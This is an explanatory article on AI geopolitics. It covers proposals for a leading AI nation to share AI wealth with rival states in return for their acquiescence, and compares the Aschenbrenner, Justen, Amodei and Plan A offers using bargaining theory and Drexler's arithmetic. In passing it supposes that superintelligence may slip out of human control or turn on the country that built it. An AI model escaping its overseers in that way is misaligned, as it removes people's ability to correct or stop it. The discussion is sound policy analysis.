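# Offering Rivals a Share of AI Wealth in Return for Their Acquiescence

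## What does it mean to offer rivals a share of AI wealth?

Offering rivals a share of AI wealth is a proposed strategy for a country that pulls ahead of others economically through artificial intelligence. The leading country would promise the others part of the new income, instead of threatening them or shutting them out, and in return they would let it pull ahead. The idea draws on growth economics and on the theory of why states go to war.

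Suppose two large countries start with economies of the same size. In one, AI systems and the robots they direct begin to do most of the work, and output grows by 20 per cent a year. The other grows by 4 per cent. After ten years the first economy is a little over four times the size of the second. People in the slower country may well be better off, since their output has risen by almost half. But their government can see that it is falling further behind, and it can still respond. It can spend heavily on its own AI programme and cut corners on safety to catch up. It can hack or bomb the data centres that run the other country's AI. At the extreme, it can go to war, perhaps with nuclear weapons. What could the faster country offer to keep it from doing any of these things?

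The faster country in this example is the *leader*, the state or coalition that is ahead in AI and in the growth that comes from it. A government can be the leader without owning the AI. Private companies build the most advanced systems in the United States, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that the government can buy what they make and that foreign governments may see little difference between the companies and the state. The paper cites research on how Chinese military analysts interpreted the success of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

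A *rival* is a slower country that can still race, sabotage or attack. A country without that power is a *bystander*, and most countries are probably bystanders. The leader hopes to buy the rival's *acquiescence*, a choice not to race, sabotage or attack while the leader pulls ahead. A rival can acquiesce while disliking the leader and opposing it on everything else.

An *economic lead* is also much less than a *decisive strategic advantage*. A state with an economic lead has a larger share of the world's output and productive capacity, but it may not be able to win a war. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage, a phrase the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in 2014, if its advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an exploratory post from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the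 same definition. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry, how much advantage an actor needs depends on its opposition, and dominating the world is probably harder than destroying it. Such an advantage may be unattainable. Patell and Guest stress that its holder would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory strike to a tolerable level, which would be very hard against a nuclear power. They also think that a rival might act on the fear of such an advantage whether or not the fear is well founded, so a leader could need a rival's acquiescence even if domination is out of reach.

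Countries have recently tended to grow at roughly steady exponential rates, and when two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio between their sizes stays constant. Forethought argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the work people do, could change this by letting a country spend its output on making more labour. More output would buy more chips and robots, which would produce more output, so the larger economy would grow faster than the smaller one. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND modelling study, describes further loops in which wide use of AI yields experience that improves it and earnings that pay for hardware a follower cannot match. In the study's simulations, these loops sometimes turn a modest head start into extreme dominance, and sometimes the follower catches up. The main force helping the follower is *diffusion*,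 the spread of technology by trade, copying, theft or publication. Forethought concedes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth by much, in which case there may be no large gap to compensate rivals for.

### What else the leader could do

A leader that does pull away has other courses open to it, and an offer makes sense only if it beats them.

With a large enough advantage in weapons or cyber-attack, the leader could coerce its rival by ordering it to stop its AI programme and punishing refusal. But before the advantage is that large, a rival that expects coercion has a reason for *preventive attack*, which is war or sabotage begun now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. Patell and Guest judge that such a war against a near-equal would be extremely damaging for the United States even if it stood a good chance of winning.

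It could exclude its rival by keeping its technology at home and trading only within its own bloc. This looks peaceful, and in Forethought's analysis a country would have to do it if it meant to outgrow everyone else, but it is expensive. No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on steps done by firms in many countries. In one of Forethought's illustrations, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third for a time. A slow separation would hurt less. Either way, the government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad and keep out spies and hackers. The excluded rival would have a strong incentive to steal the technology, and less to lose by fighting.

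Patell and Guest use *restraint* for a strategy in which the United States would decide not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if it came to have AI that would easily allow it to. They call making such threats "trampling". Restraint need not cost any money, but the United States would give up the option of using its advantage. They reply to the complaint that this is a gift to adversaries by saying that the United States benefits, because it avoids a war. They point to the Cold War, when Washington at times built its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win. Restraint is weak as a stand-alone policy because it gives the rival nothing except safety. A rival that is sure of its survival might still object to becoming poor and unimportant by comparison.

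The leader could instead share its AI wealth. It would then give up income, possibly for as long as the arrangement lasts, and the rival may spend some of what it receives on its army. Other states may also start racing in order to be paid to stop.

These courses can be combined. A donor might share wealth while credibly renouncing conquest, since money is of little use to a government that expects the donor to overthrow it. A donor can also combine sharing with coercion. In a passage that appears in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes a coalition of democracies that would seek military superiority as "the stick" and spread the benefits of AI as "the carrot". The benefits would go to a widening circle of countries that support the coalition's strategy. Its worst adversaries would be isolated, and they may see the plan less as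 an offer than as coercion with a way out.

The leader could also choose not to get so far ahead, either by preserving a balance of AI capabilities or by not building the most powerful systems. This would avoid the problem an offer is meant to solve, but it would also give up most of the wealth.

### Sharing wealth and sharing power

*Benefit sharing* is the usual name for deliberate transfers to other countries of money, access, technology or ownership that comes from AI. The term covers sharing both wealth and power. Sharing wealth, such as through a yearly cash payment or a supply of new medicines, makes the recipient richer but leaves roughly unchanged who could defeat, coerce or ignore whom. Sharing power changes that relation. A leader in AI shares power when it gives a rival the full working copy of its best AI model, offensive weapons, or a veto over what the leader builds next.

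Sharing wealth and sharing power are hard to separate. Money buys weapons and computing hardware, so a large enough payment that the leader cannot take back also transfers power, even if the treaty describes it only as sharing wealth. Access to powerful technology, on the other hand, can confer very little power. If a rival's hospitals and factories use the leader's AI over the internet, on machines that the leader can switch off, the rival gains income but becomes more dependent on the leader. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) raises this concern about poorer countries, warning that a state that has planned around promised benefits can be more vulnerable after their withdrawal than if it had never received any.

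The distinction between wealth and power matters because a leader will tend to prefer giving wealth and keeping power, while a rival that fears for its security may care mostly about power and may regard wealth without it as an allowance. Sharing power is also risky for the leader. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which transferring AI technology narrows the gap and so tempts the laggard into a race it would otherwise have thought hopeless.

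### Paying to stop a rival, and giving for other reasons

Most writing about sharing the gains from AI concerns fairness. Dennis and colleagues sort the motives for sharing into three groups. Some advocates want to speed up growth in poor countries and spread the gains from automation. Others want those countries to be able to develop and regulate AI for themselves. The third group of motives is geopolitical, where states share to win partners, to get others to adopt safety standards, or to make racing less attractive. Dennis and colleagues briefly mention the geopolitical case that matters most here, in which a United States with an extremely dominant position in AI might share with competitor states, in a restricted and conditional way, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive. They add that this would be politically harder and more dangerous than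 sharing with anyone else.

An offer to a rival and a development transfer can use the same instrument, such as a fund that pays out a percentage of AI profits, but they differ in nearly every other way. A development transfer goes to people who need it and succeeds if fewer people are poor, whereas an offer to a rival goes to those who could do damage and succeeds if they do none. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, many of them in countries that could not threaten an AI leader, and a leader concerned only with acquiescence would have no reason to pay them. The payments to a rival are also conditional, and would stop if the rival attacked the data centres. Some may find this distasteful, and it is fair to ask whether it rewards the ability to threaten, but the argument for it rests on a claim about how much would be lost in a conflict, not on generosity.

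### Why a bargain usually exists

The political scientist James Fearon argued that because war destroys things, two states that fight end up with less between them than if they had agreed on the same outcome beforehand. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the example of two states that must divide $100. Either may go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each side (half of 100, less 20). A state that does not enjoy gambling should accept any division that gives it more than $30, so every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting. This set of agreements is called the *bargaining range*.

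In general terms, let the stakes equal 1, let the leader win a war with probability *p*, and let war cost the leader *c*<sub>L</sub> and the rival *c*<sub>R</sub>. War is worth *p* − *c*<sub>L</sub> to the leader and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>R</sub> to the rival, so both prefer peace whenever the leader's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>L</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>R</sub>. This range is *c*<sub>L</sub> + *c*<sub>R</sub> wide, the total cost of fighting, so it exists as long as war costs anything. If the leader is stronger, the range shifts in its favour but does not narrow. If the leader in Fearon's example had a 70 per cent chance of winning, it would insist on at least $50, and the rival would settle for anything above $10. An essay published by IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies conflict, makes the general point that the likely winner should get the better deal, but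 both sides still gain by making one.

Fearon needs three assumptions to show that a bargaining range exists. The states must know that there is some true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. They must not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a sure share of the same expected value. And they must be able to divide whatever they are fighting over. He thinks the last assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because states can pay each other. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. The war happened anyway, so a bargaining range doesn't guarantee that states will reach a deal.

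The two states in the example can fail to reach a deal if they disagree about who would win. If both are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both. Such disagreement is easy to imagine with AI, because informed people differ enormously about how much power it will bring. But Patell and Guest note that uncertainty can also help, because a rival needs less reassurance to stay below the threshold of war if it is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible or whether the United States would abuse one.

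In 1995, Fearon also asked the question behind this strategy, though he was not writing about AI. A rising state does not want its declining competitor to attack while an attack could still succeed, so what stops it from offering concessions, now and in the future, that would make the competitor prefer peace? His answer is the *commitment problem*, in which a bargain that both sides would prefer fails because one of them will later be strong enough to break it.

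For an offer of AI wealth to work, the rival must want the share, which it may not if it values rank or independence more. It must also believe that the payments will continue after its chance to attack has passed. And the leader must be willing to keep paying through changes of government, long after its voters have stopped thinking about the danger that prompted the offer. Meeting one of these conditions can make another harder to meet. A larger share is more attractive to the rival but harder for the leader to keep paying, and a rival that understands this has more reason to doubt a generous promise.

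## Who has proposed such offers, and on what terms?

The modern version of the offer dates from 2024, when three writers proposed forms of it within about four months. In June Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, included it in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at everything. Michel Justen, then on an AI governance fellowship, worked out two uses for it in August. Dario Amodei included it in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in October. All three want the United States and its allies to stay ahead and to pay other countries out of the proceeds. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, instead proposed Plan A, a deal in which the United States would let China catch up.

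The two sides disagree mostly about whether a lead in AI is safe to have. Aschenbrenner and Amodei think a lead protects its holder and allows time to make AI safe. The AI Futures Project thinks a country racing to keep its lead will probably lose control of its own AI. On that view, the leader gives up much less by letting a rival catch up.

### Offers that keep the lead

Aschenbrenner did not expect the United States and China to agree to slow down, because he thought any such agreement would be unstable. Once AI can do AI research, a country that quietly broke the agreement might be far ahead within months, and both governments would know it. He therefore proposed that the United States race first and offer China and its other adversaries a deal once it was clear that the Americans would win. The United States would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful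 benefits of superintelligence. In exchange, they would accept common safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. The guarantee is close to what Patell and Guest call restraint, to which Aschenbrenner adds shared wealth.

Aschenbrenner proposes that even a state that has already won should offer a deal, because he wants to avoid a tense standoff and worries that a desperate government might attack or sabotage the American project at the last moment.

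He also describes a broader offer that borrows from Atoms for Peace, the programme through which the United States began sharing civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. Other countries, including dictatorships, would receive the peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States would not use superintelligence to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI they deploy, and accept limits on uses that could also serve a military purpose. Close allies (Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries) would join the American project itself, contributing researchers, chip factories and industry. Aschenbrenner hopes that they would also act as a check on how Washington used its power.

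He says little about enforcement because American superiority is supposed to ensure compliance. He expects a rival to negotiate once it realises that refusing would leave it facing a country it could not match. The plan is weakest before the offer arrives, because the rival must go through years of racing in which its chances get worse, and Fearon's argument gives it a reason to attack during those years. It would help if the rival knew in advance that a generous offer was coming, but it would have to hear that from the American government, not just from a private citizen's essay.

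Justen's proposal depends less on a particular forecast. He asked what the United States could get in return for sharing the benefits of AI, and one possibility was members for a coalition on AI safety. Here he draws on Chips for Peace, Cullen O'Keefe's proposal for a group of states, probably led by the United States, that would regulate AI at home and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. The shared benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation. For example, an ally might get monitored access to advanced American models that are not on public sale, and in return act at home to keep weaponised AI from spreading.

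The United States could also protect its lead by offering benefits to both friendly countries and competitors. Taiwan and other countries in the chip supply chain might get money and more military protection. In return, they would keep supplying the American AI effort and support tougher sanctions and export controls against competitors. A competitor might get specialised AI models that are much more useful for defence than for attack if it credibly committed to stop some of its riskiest AI development and not to steal American models. Justen hopes that a leader with a secure lead could slow down and do more safety work. But if Washington did all of this at once, it would be offering Beijing benefits while paying China's neighbours to support tighter restrictions on it, and it is hard to say whether Beijing would trust the offer.

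Justen doubts that ordinary benefits would secure a very large concession, such as China agreeing to stop developing extremely advanced AI altogether. China might worry that the United States would break the agreement, keep the technology for itself and leave China with little in return, and it might attack American data centres before that happened. For a deal like that, he thinks the United States should consider sharing power as well as wealth. Most of the benefits he lists stop short of sharing power. They include cash, energy, infrastructure, supervised access to AI systems, help with missile defence, and seats on the bodies that test American AI or debate its ethics.

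He would enforce the deal by the usual diplomatic means, such as treaties, international inspectors and penalties that both sides agree on beforehand. He also likes small steps that each side can undo. China, for example, could halt its AI programme without dismantling it, and restart if the United States cheated. He does not say what should happen if a competitor turns the offer down, though presumably the race would go on. He does not draft an agreement, because he thinks it is too early to know which ones would be feasible. He warns that if Washington shows it is willing to pay a great deal for a halt, other governments may conclude that AI is the technology that matters most, and race harder.

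Amodei asks for more than either of them. To be able to both threaten and reward other countries, his coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would ask other countries to support its strategy of promoting democracy. The worst adversaries would be the last to accept, once isolation had left them better off taking the same terms as everyone else. They would give up competing with the democracies in return for the benefits of AI and would avoid a fight with a stronger opponent.

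Most of the early recipients would therefore be bystanders. Paying them does nothing directly to satisfy the rival, but it leaves the rival with fewer friends and trading partners if it refuses. The coalition would be worsening the rival's alternative to a deal as well as raising its own offer. That may well work, but the rival can see it happening and has a reason to act before it is isolated.

It is also unclear whether Beijing could accept the terms. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in a rival's affairs, but Amodei hopes that AI will help information flow more freely, including through services that autocracies cannot block. He also imagines that the democracies' advantage could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed that is unlikely to appeal to the Chinese Communist Party. A government that sees uncensored information as a threat to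 its survival would have trouble telling the benefits Amodei describes apart from an attempt to bring it down.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied to Amodei in the same month with an essay called *The Hopium Wars*. He objects that the coalition would have nothing to hand out, because nobody knows how to control the AI it would be racing to build. He calls this a suicide race, in which both sides lose terribly as soon as either finishes, rather than an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He wants the United States and China each to set binding safety standards for their own AI companies, out of self-interest, as they do for other dangerous industries. Companies would then compete to build "tool AI", systems that do useful jobs and stay under human control, and he thinks these could deliver much of what Amodei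 promises in medicine and elsewhere.

If Tegmark is right, the leader hardly needs to pay its rival at all, since each government would hold back to protect itself. His argument rests mostly on the technical claim that the problem of controlling superintelligence will not be solved in time, and experts disagree about that. Even if the claim is true, both governments have to believe it. A government that thinks it can control superintelligence will see it as an advantage rather than a danger, and a rival that expects this will not be reassured by Tegmark's reasoning.

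Amodei has since moved some way towards slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he wrote that recursive self-improvement, where AI does the work of building better AI, was starting to happen across the industry. The news agency ANI reported that he set out three steps: outside evaluators would work inside the AI companies, the companies would coordinate on the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. This is a real change from 2024, when he wanted the democracies to scale up quickly. But the three steps concern speed and inspection, not sharing the gains, and a coordinated pace could also leave the United States in front.

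### Plan A gives up the lead

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario from the present to 2040, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by ten years. They do this through a deal between the major powers, centred on a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted Thomas Larsen, who led the work, as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

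Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the scenario's rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay that gives his own opinions and not the group's. The scenario assumes that American leaders make good decisions, but everyone else has to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart the United States when they have reason to. The group is therefore defending China's acceptance as plausible, but only assuming Washington's.

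In Alexander's account, China accepts for two reasons. It shares American fears that AI is moving too fast, disrupting society and perhaps endangering everyone. It is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The tie is the central part of the offer, and it affects research secrets, the capabilities of AI systems, and economic growth.

The group recommends what it calls total research transparency. AI companies would publish nearly everything about how they build their systems, including algorithms, code, experiments and training runs, and any company, in China or elsewhere, could use the results. Research secrets are the main advantage that leading AI companies have over their competitors, so a company that had to publish each discovery would gain little by racing to make the next one.

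The companies would still keep the model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained AI system, because someone who stole them could misuse the system or speed up a hidden project. To protect the weights, the plan separates the data centres that serve customers from those that do research, and limits data leaving the research centres to about one megabyte a second, which is enough for most algorithms but far too little for the weights of a large model. Outsiders could buy computing time in the research centres and run experiments on the newest models with the same access as the companies' own researchers.

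The group has made rough guesses at how much of the world's progress in algorithms would leak under different rules. It estimates about 67 per cent under full transparency, about 47 per cent if auditors worked inside the research sites and released only edited reports, and about 14 per cent if researchers could not leave or communicate with the outside at all. The group says it has no particular expertise in security and would like experts to produce better numbers. It accepts the extra leakage because it is more worried about bad regulation than about secret projects. Outside scientists can't check a company's safety claims if they can't see the research behind them.

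The two governments would also cap the capabilities of AI systems and raise the cap together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would hold it at about the level of the best human experts while researchers, helped by large numbers of these AIs, worked on making more powerful systems safe. A company that reached the cap would have to wait there with its methods published, so its competitors could catch up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the slowdown and the transparency would be enough by themselves to bring this about. By the mid-2030s in the scenario, several companies in several countries have AI of roughly the same quality, and it has become a commodity.

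The proposals would restrict economic growth in a similar way. Alexander imagines the American economy growing by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent. After ten years the United States would have gained on China by a factor of about nine and could easily crush it. To prevent this, countries would confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor closely. Kokotajlo also describes a limit, under which no country's economy may more than double in a year. Governments would enforce it by capping computing hardware and letting countries trade their allowances. If the American and Chinese economies both grew at that limit, neither would gain on the other.

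China's share under Plan A is therefore mostly the ability to produce its own wealth. As Alexander describes it, the explicit promise of a share goes to other countries, which would follow the rules and get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs, part of the wealth that AI later creates, and something a little short of a vote. Alexander calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. That seems to overlook countries with a piece of the chip supply chain, which have something to bargain with, though most others don't. 80,000 Hours reports that the agreement would eventually include those supply-chain countries and every country with a major AI programme.

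The sums could be enormous. In the scenario, the United States pays its citizens a dividend that rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. These figures depend on growth rates that few economists expect.

#### What each side has to accept

In exchange for the tie, both countries would give up the option of letting AI improve itself as fast as it can, and they would open their data centres to each other. Neither would have to trust the other. As Alexander describes it, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories, in Taiwan, the United States and China, can make them. They would then track down existing chips by using customer records and looking for very large data centres, which are hard to hide. Finally, they would move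 nearly all chips into licensed sites where each side's inspectors could monitor the other.

The group estimates that the search would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It assumes that China might hide the rest and use them for the most dangerous military AI it could build, and it calculates that such a project would need more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage. The timetable is based partly on that estimate, because the slowdown has to achieve its purpose before a hidden project could succeed. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars and add at most about one per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

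Computing hardware keeps accumulating during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, the race would restart with ten or even a hundred times as much hardware and run much faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that how much this matters depends on how dangerous the race seemed to begin with. Someone who thinks the present race is 99 per cent likely to kill everyone would see almost no added danger in a faster one, but someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, and thinks limited hardware would have prevented an explosion in AI progress, might find that Plan A had made matters much worse.

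The group's answer, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction, is to make the new hardware easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Each side could then destroy the other's data centres without killing anyone or attacking its home territory. Forethought explains that American chips would also need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working, which China could stop sending if it found that the United States had broken the agreement. The aim is to return both countries to roughly where they stood before the deal. This is a large concession by the leader, which keeps control under the other proposals. Plan A would also let its rival shut down the leader's chips, which makes it a clear case of sharing power.

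Kokotajlo does not think of the plan as a single treaty. In an interview excerpt published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he compares it with American and Soviet planning in the Second World War, when the two governments distrusted and spied on each other while their staffs coordinated every day. He also compares it with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, where the leading power restrained itself to some extent to get a deal. He thinks the leader has better reasons for restraint with AI than with nuclear weapons. An arsenal was very unlikely to go off by accident, and no president could have used one to become dictator at home. AI might turn on the country that built it, or let a few people seize control there. Anyone who thinks these dangers are remote will find the sacrifices Plan A requires much too great.

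#### What happens if China says no

In the scenario, the alternative to a deal is a race. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a president who rejected a deal, or thought one was impossible, would be left with Plan D, which is racing flat out, or Plan C, which slows down at least a little for safety. China would be behind under either plan, and the scenario relies on it disliking that position. That is the only threat, since nobody proposes to bomb China's data centres if it refuses to sign.

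Kokotajlo has since partly changed his mind and now wants the United States to regulate first, then invite China to match it. He told Lawfare that a deal is more likely if the United States has already put a good version of the rules in place at home. He adds that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too. This makes regulating first less risky for the United States, but it also gives China less reason to sign, because the slowdown would already have given it some of what the deal was supposed to offer.

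Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the group treats China's present lack of interest as ignorance that events will correct. He thinks Chinese leaders could understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control. An international arrangement would expose their research, limit their military and weaken the Party's control, and the Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its security. This objection is serious, and it applies at least as strongly to the three offers of 2024, because all of them would leave China dependent on American technology, whereas Plan A would let it keep its own companies and regulators.

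A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement worried that China would sign too easily. The group puts the chance that a secret Chinese project wins at under 10 per cent and concludes that such a project would not be worth trying. The reader points out that China could be better off without winning, since signing would slow the Americans whatever happened to the secret project. The reader summarizes Plan A as the United States giving up some of its lead for several years of safety research, knowing that China would cheat in small ways and eventually leave. That summary is fair, and the group could accept most of it. The group estimates that something like Plan A has a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does.

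Some proposals fall between keeping the lead and giving it up. Nick Bostrom's Open Global Investment would let foreigners buy shares in the leading AI companies, and others have suggested a joint US–China laboratory. *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, also includes a US–China treaty, but as part of a forecast rather than a proposal. The table compares the four offers described above.

| | Aschenbrenner (June 2024) | Justen (August 2024) | Amodei (October 2024) | Plan A (July 2026) |
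|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Offered** | Peaceful benefits of superintelligence; no interference | Money, monitored AI access, defensive technology; possibly some power | Benefits of powerful AI | Published research, an equal ceiling on AI, matched limits on growth |
| **Asked in return** | No rival superintelligence; safety rules | Safety rules, or a halt to the riskiest AI work and to theft | Support for the coalition; from adversaries, an end to competition | A slowdown, inspections, joint control of chips |
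| **Recipients** | Allies first, then others; adversaries once the US is sure to win | Allies and competitors | A widening circle, with adversaries last | China, then other countries |
| **Enforcement** | American superiority | Inspectors, agreed penalties, reversible steps | Military superiority and control of chips | Mutual inspection and the power to destroy each other's new data centres |
| **If the rival refuses** | It faces a winner alone | Not specified | Isolation and a stronger opponent | The race continues |
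| **Leader's lead** | Kept | Kept | Kept | Given up |

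## Why might a share of a much larger economy satisfy a rival?

All four offers assume that a rival would rather take a share of a richer world than fight over who controls it. The engineer Eric Drexler argued for this assumption in a 2018 talk in London and again in the essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). "Paretotopian", from the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto, describes futures that almost everyone would prefer to the present.

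When two sides divide a fixed stock of resources, whatever one gains the other loses. Moderate growth doesn't help much. Suppose each side holds half and the total grows by 50 per cent. If one side then takes 90 per cent of the new total, the other keeps less than a third of what it had before. But if the total grows a thousandfold, the side that gets only a tenth ends up with 200 times its old holding. A tenth leaves it better off once the total has grown more than fivefold.

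Drexler argues that the stronger side would gain little by taking nine tenths instead of half, and that "greed brings risk". He values wealth by its logarithm, so every doubling is worth the same amount. For a side that starts with half the wealth, an even split after the economy has grown a thousandfold is worth ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units of utility, and nine tenths is worth ln 1,800, or about 7.5. The even split therefore provides 92 per cent of the benefit of nine tenths. Trying to get the other 8 per cent could start a conflict in which both sides lose everything they stood to gain.

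### When a grab stops paying

Suppose one of two equal sides can try to take 90 per cent of everything, and if it fails it will have a tenth of what it holds today. If the original total is 1, the side holds 0.5 now and would have 0.05 after a failure.

If resources are fixed, a successful grab brings a gain of ln(0.9/0.5), about 0.59, and a failed one brings a loss of ln(0.5/0.05), about 2.30. With a probability *p* of failure, the grab is worthwhile only while (1 − *p*) × 0.59 is greater than *p* × 2.30, which requires *p* to be below 0.59/(0.59 + 2.30), or about 20 per cent.

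After a thousandfold expansion, the side has 500 if it settles for half and 900 if its grab succeeds. The gain from success is still 0.59, because the ratio of 900 to 500 is the same as that of 0.9 to 0.5. But the loss from failure, a fall from 500 to 0.05, is now ln 10,000, or about 9.21. The highest chance of failure worth accepting drops to 0.59/(0.59 + 9.21), or about 6 per cent. A government that would have accepted a one-in-six chance of ruin before the expansion should now refuse a one-in-fifteen chance.

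Now suppose that utility is linear, so that every extra unit of wealth is worth as much as the last. With fixed resources, the side gains 0.4 if the grab succeeds and loses 0.45 if it fails, so the grab is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 47 per cent. After the expansion, the side gains 400 or loses 499.95, which lowers the threshold only slightly, to about 44 per cent.

The table also covers smaller expansions and a third kind of utility, in which each doubling is worth half as much as the one before. It gives the risk of failure at which the grab is no longer worthwhile.

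| Growth in total resources | Every unit worth the same | Every doubling worth the same | Each doubling worth half the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 20% | 4.7% |
| Tenfold | 45% | 11% | 0.4% |
| Hundredfold | 44% | 8% | 0.04% |
| Thousandfold | 44% | 6% | 0.004% |

The argument therefore depends on satiable wants, meaning wants that a finite amount of wealth can mostly satisfy. A government that mainly wants its people to be healthy, housed and safe belongs towards the right of the table, while one that wants as much territory or industry as it can get belongs on the left.

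A rival deciding whether to attack faces a similar choice, usually with worse odds. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war and taking 90 per cent of the thousandfold economy, and a 70 per cent chance of ending with 0.05 of today's economy. If its utility is logarithmic, it values fighting the same as a guaranteed 0.95 of today's economy, which is about a thousandth of the new economy and nearly twice what it has now. If its utility is linear, it should hold out for 27 per cent of the new economy. Fearon's bargaining range exists in both cases, but a rival with satiable wants would accept a far smaller share. No real state would settle for a thousandth, mostly for reasons other than consumption.

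The arithmetic also assumes that a side whose grab fails loses the whole expansion. If it instead kept a tenth of its *new* share, it would fall from 500 to 50, and the threshold would be back at 20 per cent. So growth makes a side more cautious only about conflicts that would stop the growth or exclude that side from it. A nuclear war would do that, but a rival might lose very little from a failed attempt to hack a data centre, and nothing from a quiet attempt to catch up. Drexler's argument is therefore much stronger against war than against sabotage or racing.

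In a footnote, Drexler raises a difficulty with logarithmic utility. It implies that someone living on $100,000 a year should care as much about going from $100 million to $200 million as about going from $100,000 to $200,000, but most people would care far more about the second. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on one's circumstances when judging it. From today's position, the difference between half and nine tenths of an enormous total looks small, and he thinks it looks smaller than the logarithm implies. This helps his argument only if the two sides in effect make a single decision before the expansion. If they decide year by year, a government that has grown used to being rich may want each new doubling as much as it wanted the last.

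*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives another reason to settle early. Nobody yet knows for certain who will build advanced AI, and most people would pay to avoid a large gamble with their wealth, so an agreement to redistribute some of the gains would work like insurance. Under logarithmic utility, an even chance of holding 900 or 100 is worth only as much as a certain 300, while an equal split would give each side 500. Such an agreement becomes harder to reach once one side can see that it is winning.

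### How large could the economy become?

Drexler offers the factor of 1,000 as an illustration, not a forecast. An economy growing at 3.5 per cent a year, which he gives as the usual rate of world growth, would take about 200 years to grow that much, and no government plans that far ahead. At 20 per cent it would take 38 years, and at the 150 per cent that Alexander imagines for the American economy it would take seven and a half.

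The energy available gives one estimate of the most an economy could grow. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies how advanced AI could change the economy, notes that humanity uses about 10<sup>13</sup> watts and that about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5 or 10 per cent of that sunlight would give each person about a million watts. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so if computers became as efficient as brains, each person's million watts could run the equivalent of 50,000 brains.

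These AIs would work all 8,760 hours of the year. At $100 an hour, a wage millions of Americans already exceed, each would do almost $900,000 worth of work a year, and 50,000 of them would do about $44 billion worth. Shulman rounds this up to more than $50 billion for every person on Earth. The rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much energy.

These figures describe what physics would allow, not national income. Skilled work would no longer sell for $100 an hour if there were 50,000 times as many skilled workers as people. The estimate also assumes machines that match biology, enormous construction, and governments that permit it. Shulman thinks some governments will permit it, because if they refused, another country would become a hundred times richer.

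Bostrom and colleagues estimate that 5 per cent of world output could pay everyone alive $40,000 a year if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, which is about six doublings. Income per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century. They cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that after human-level machine intelligence arrives, in the form of emulated human brains, output might double every year or even every month.

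Most economists expect far less growth than Drexler describes. But the table shows that about two thirds of the fall in the logarithmic threshold comes with the first tenfold expansion. In the example that opened the first section, the two countries' combined output nearly quadruples in ten years, and a grab stops being worthwhile at a failure risk of about 14 per cent. So a much smaller boom than Drexler's would still make both sides more careful, provided that their wants are satiable. A small share would also give the rival less, however. If the total only quadrupled, a rival that started with half and received a tenth would be poorer than before.

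### What a share does to the incentive to race

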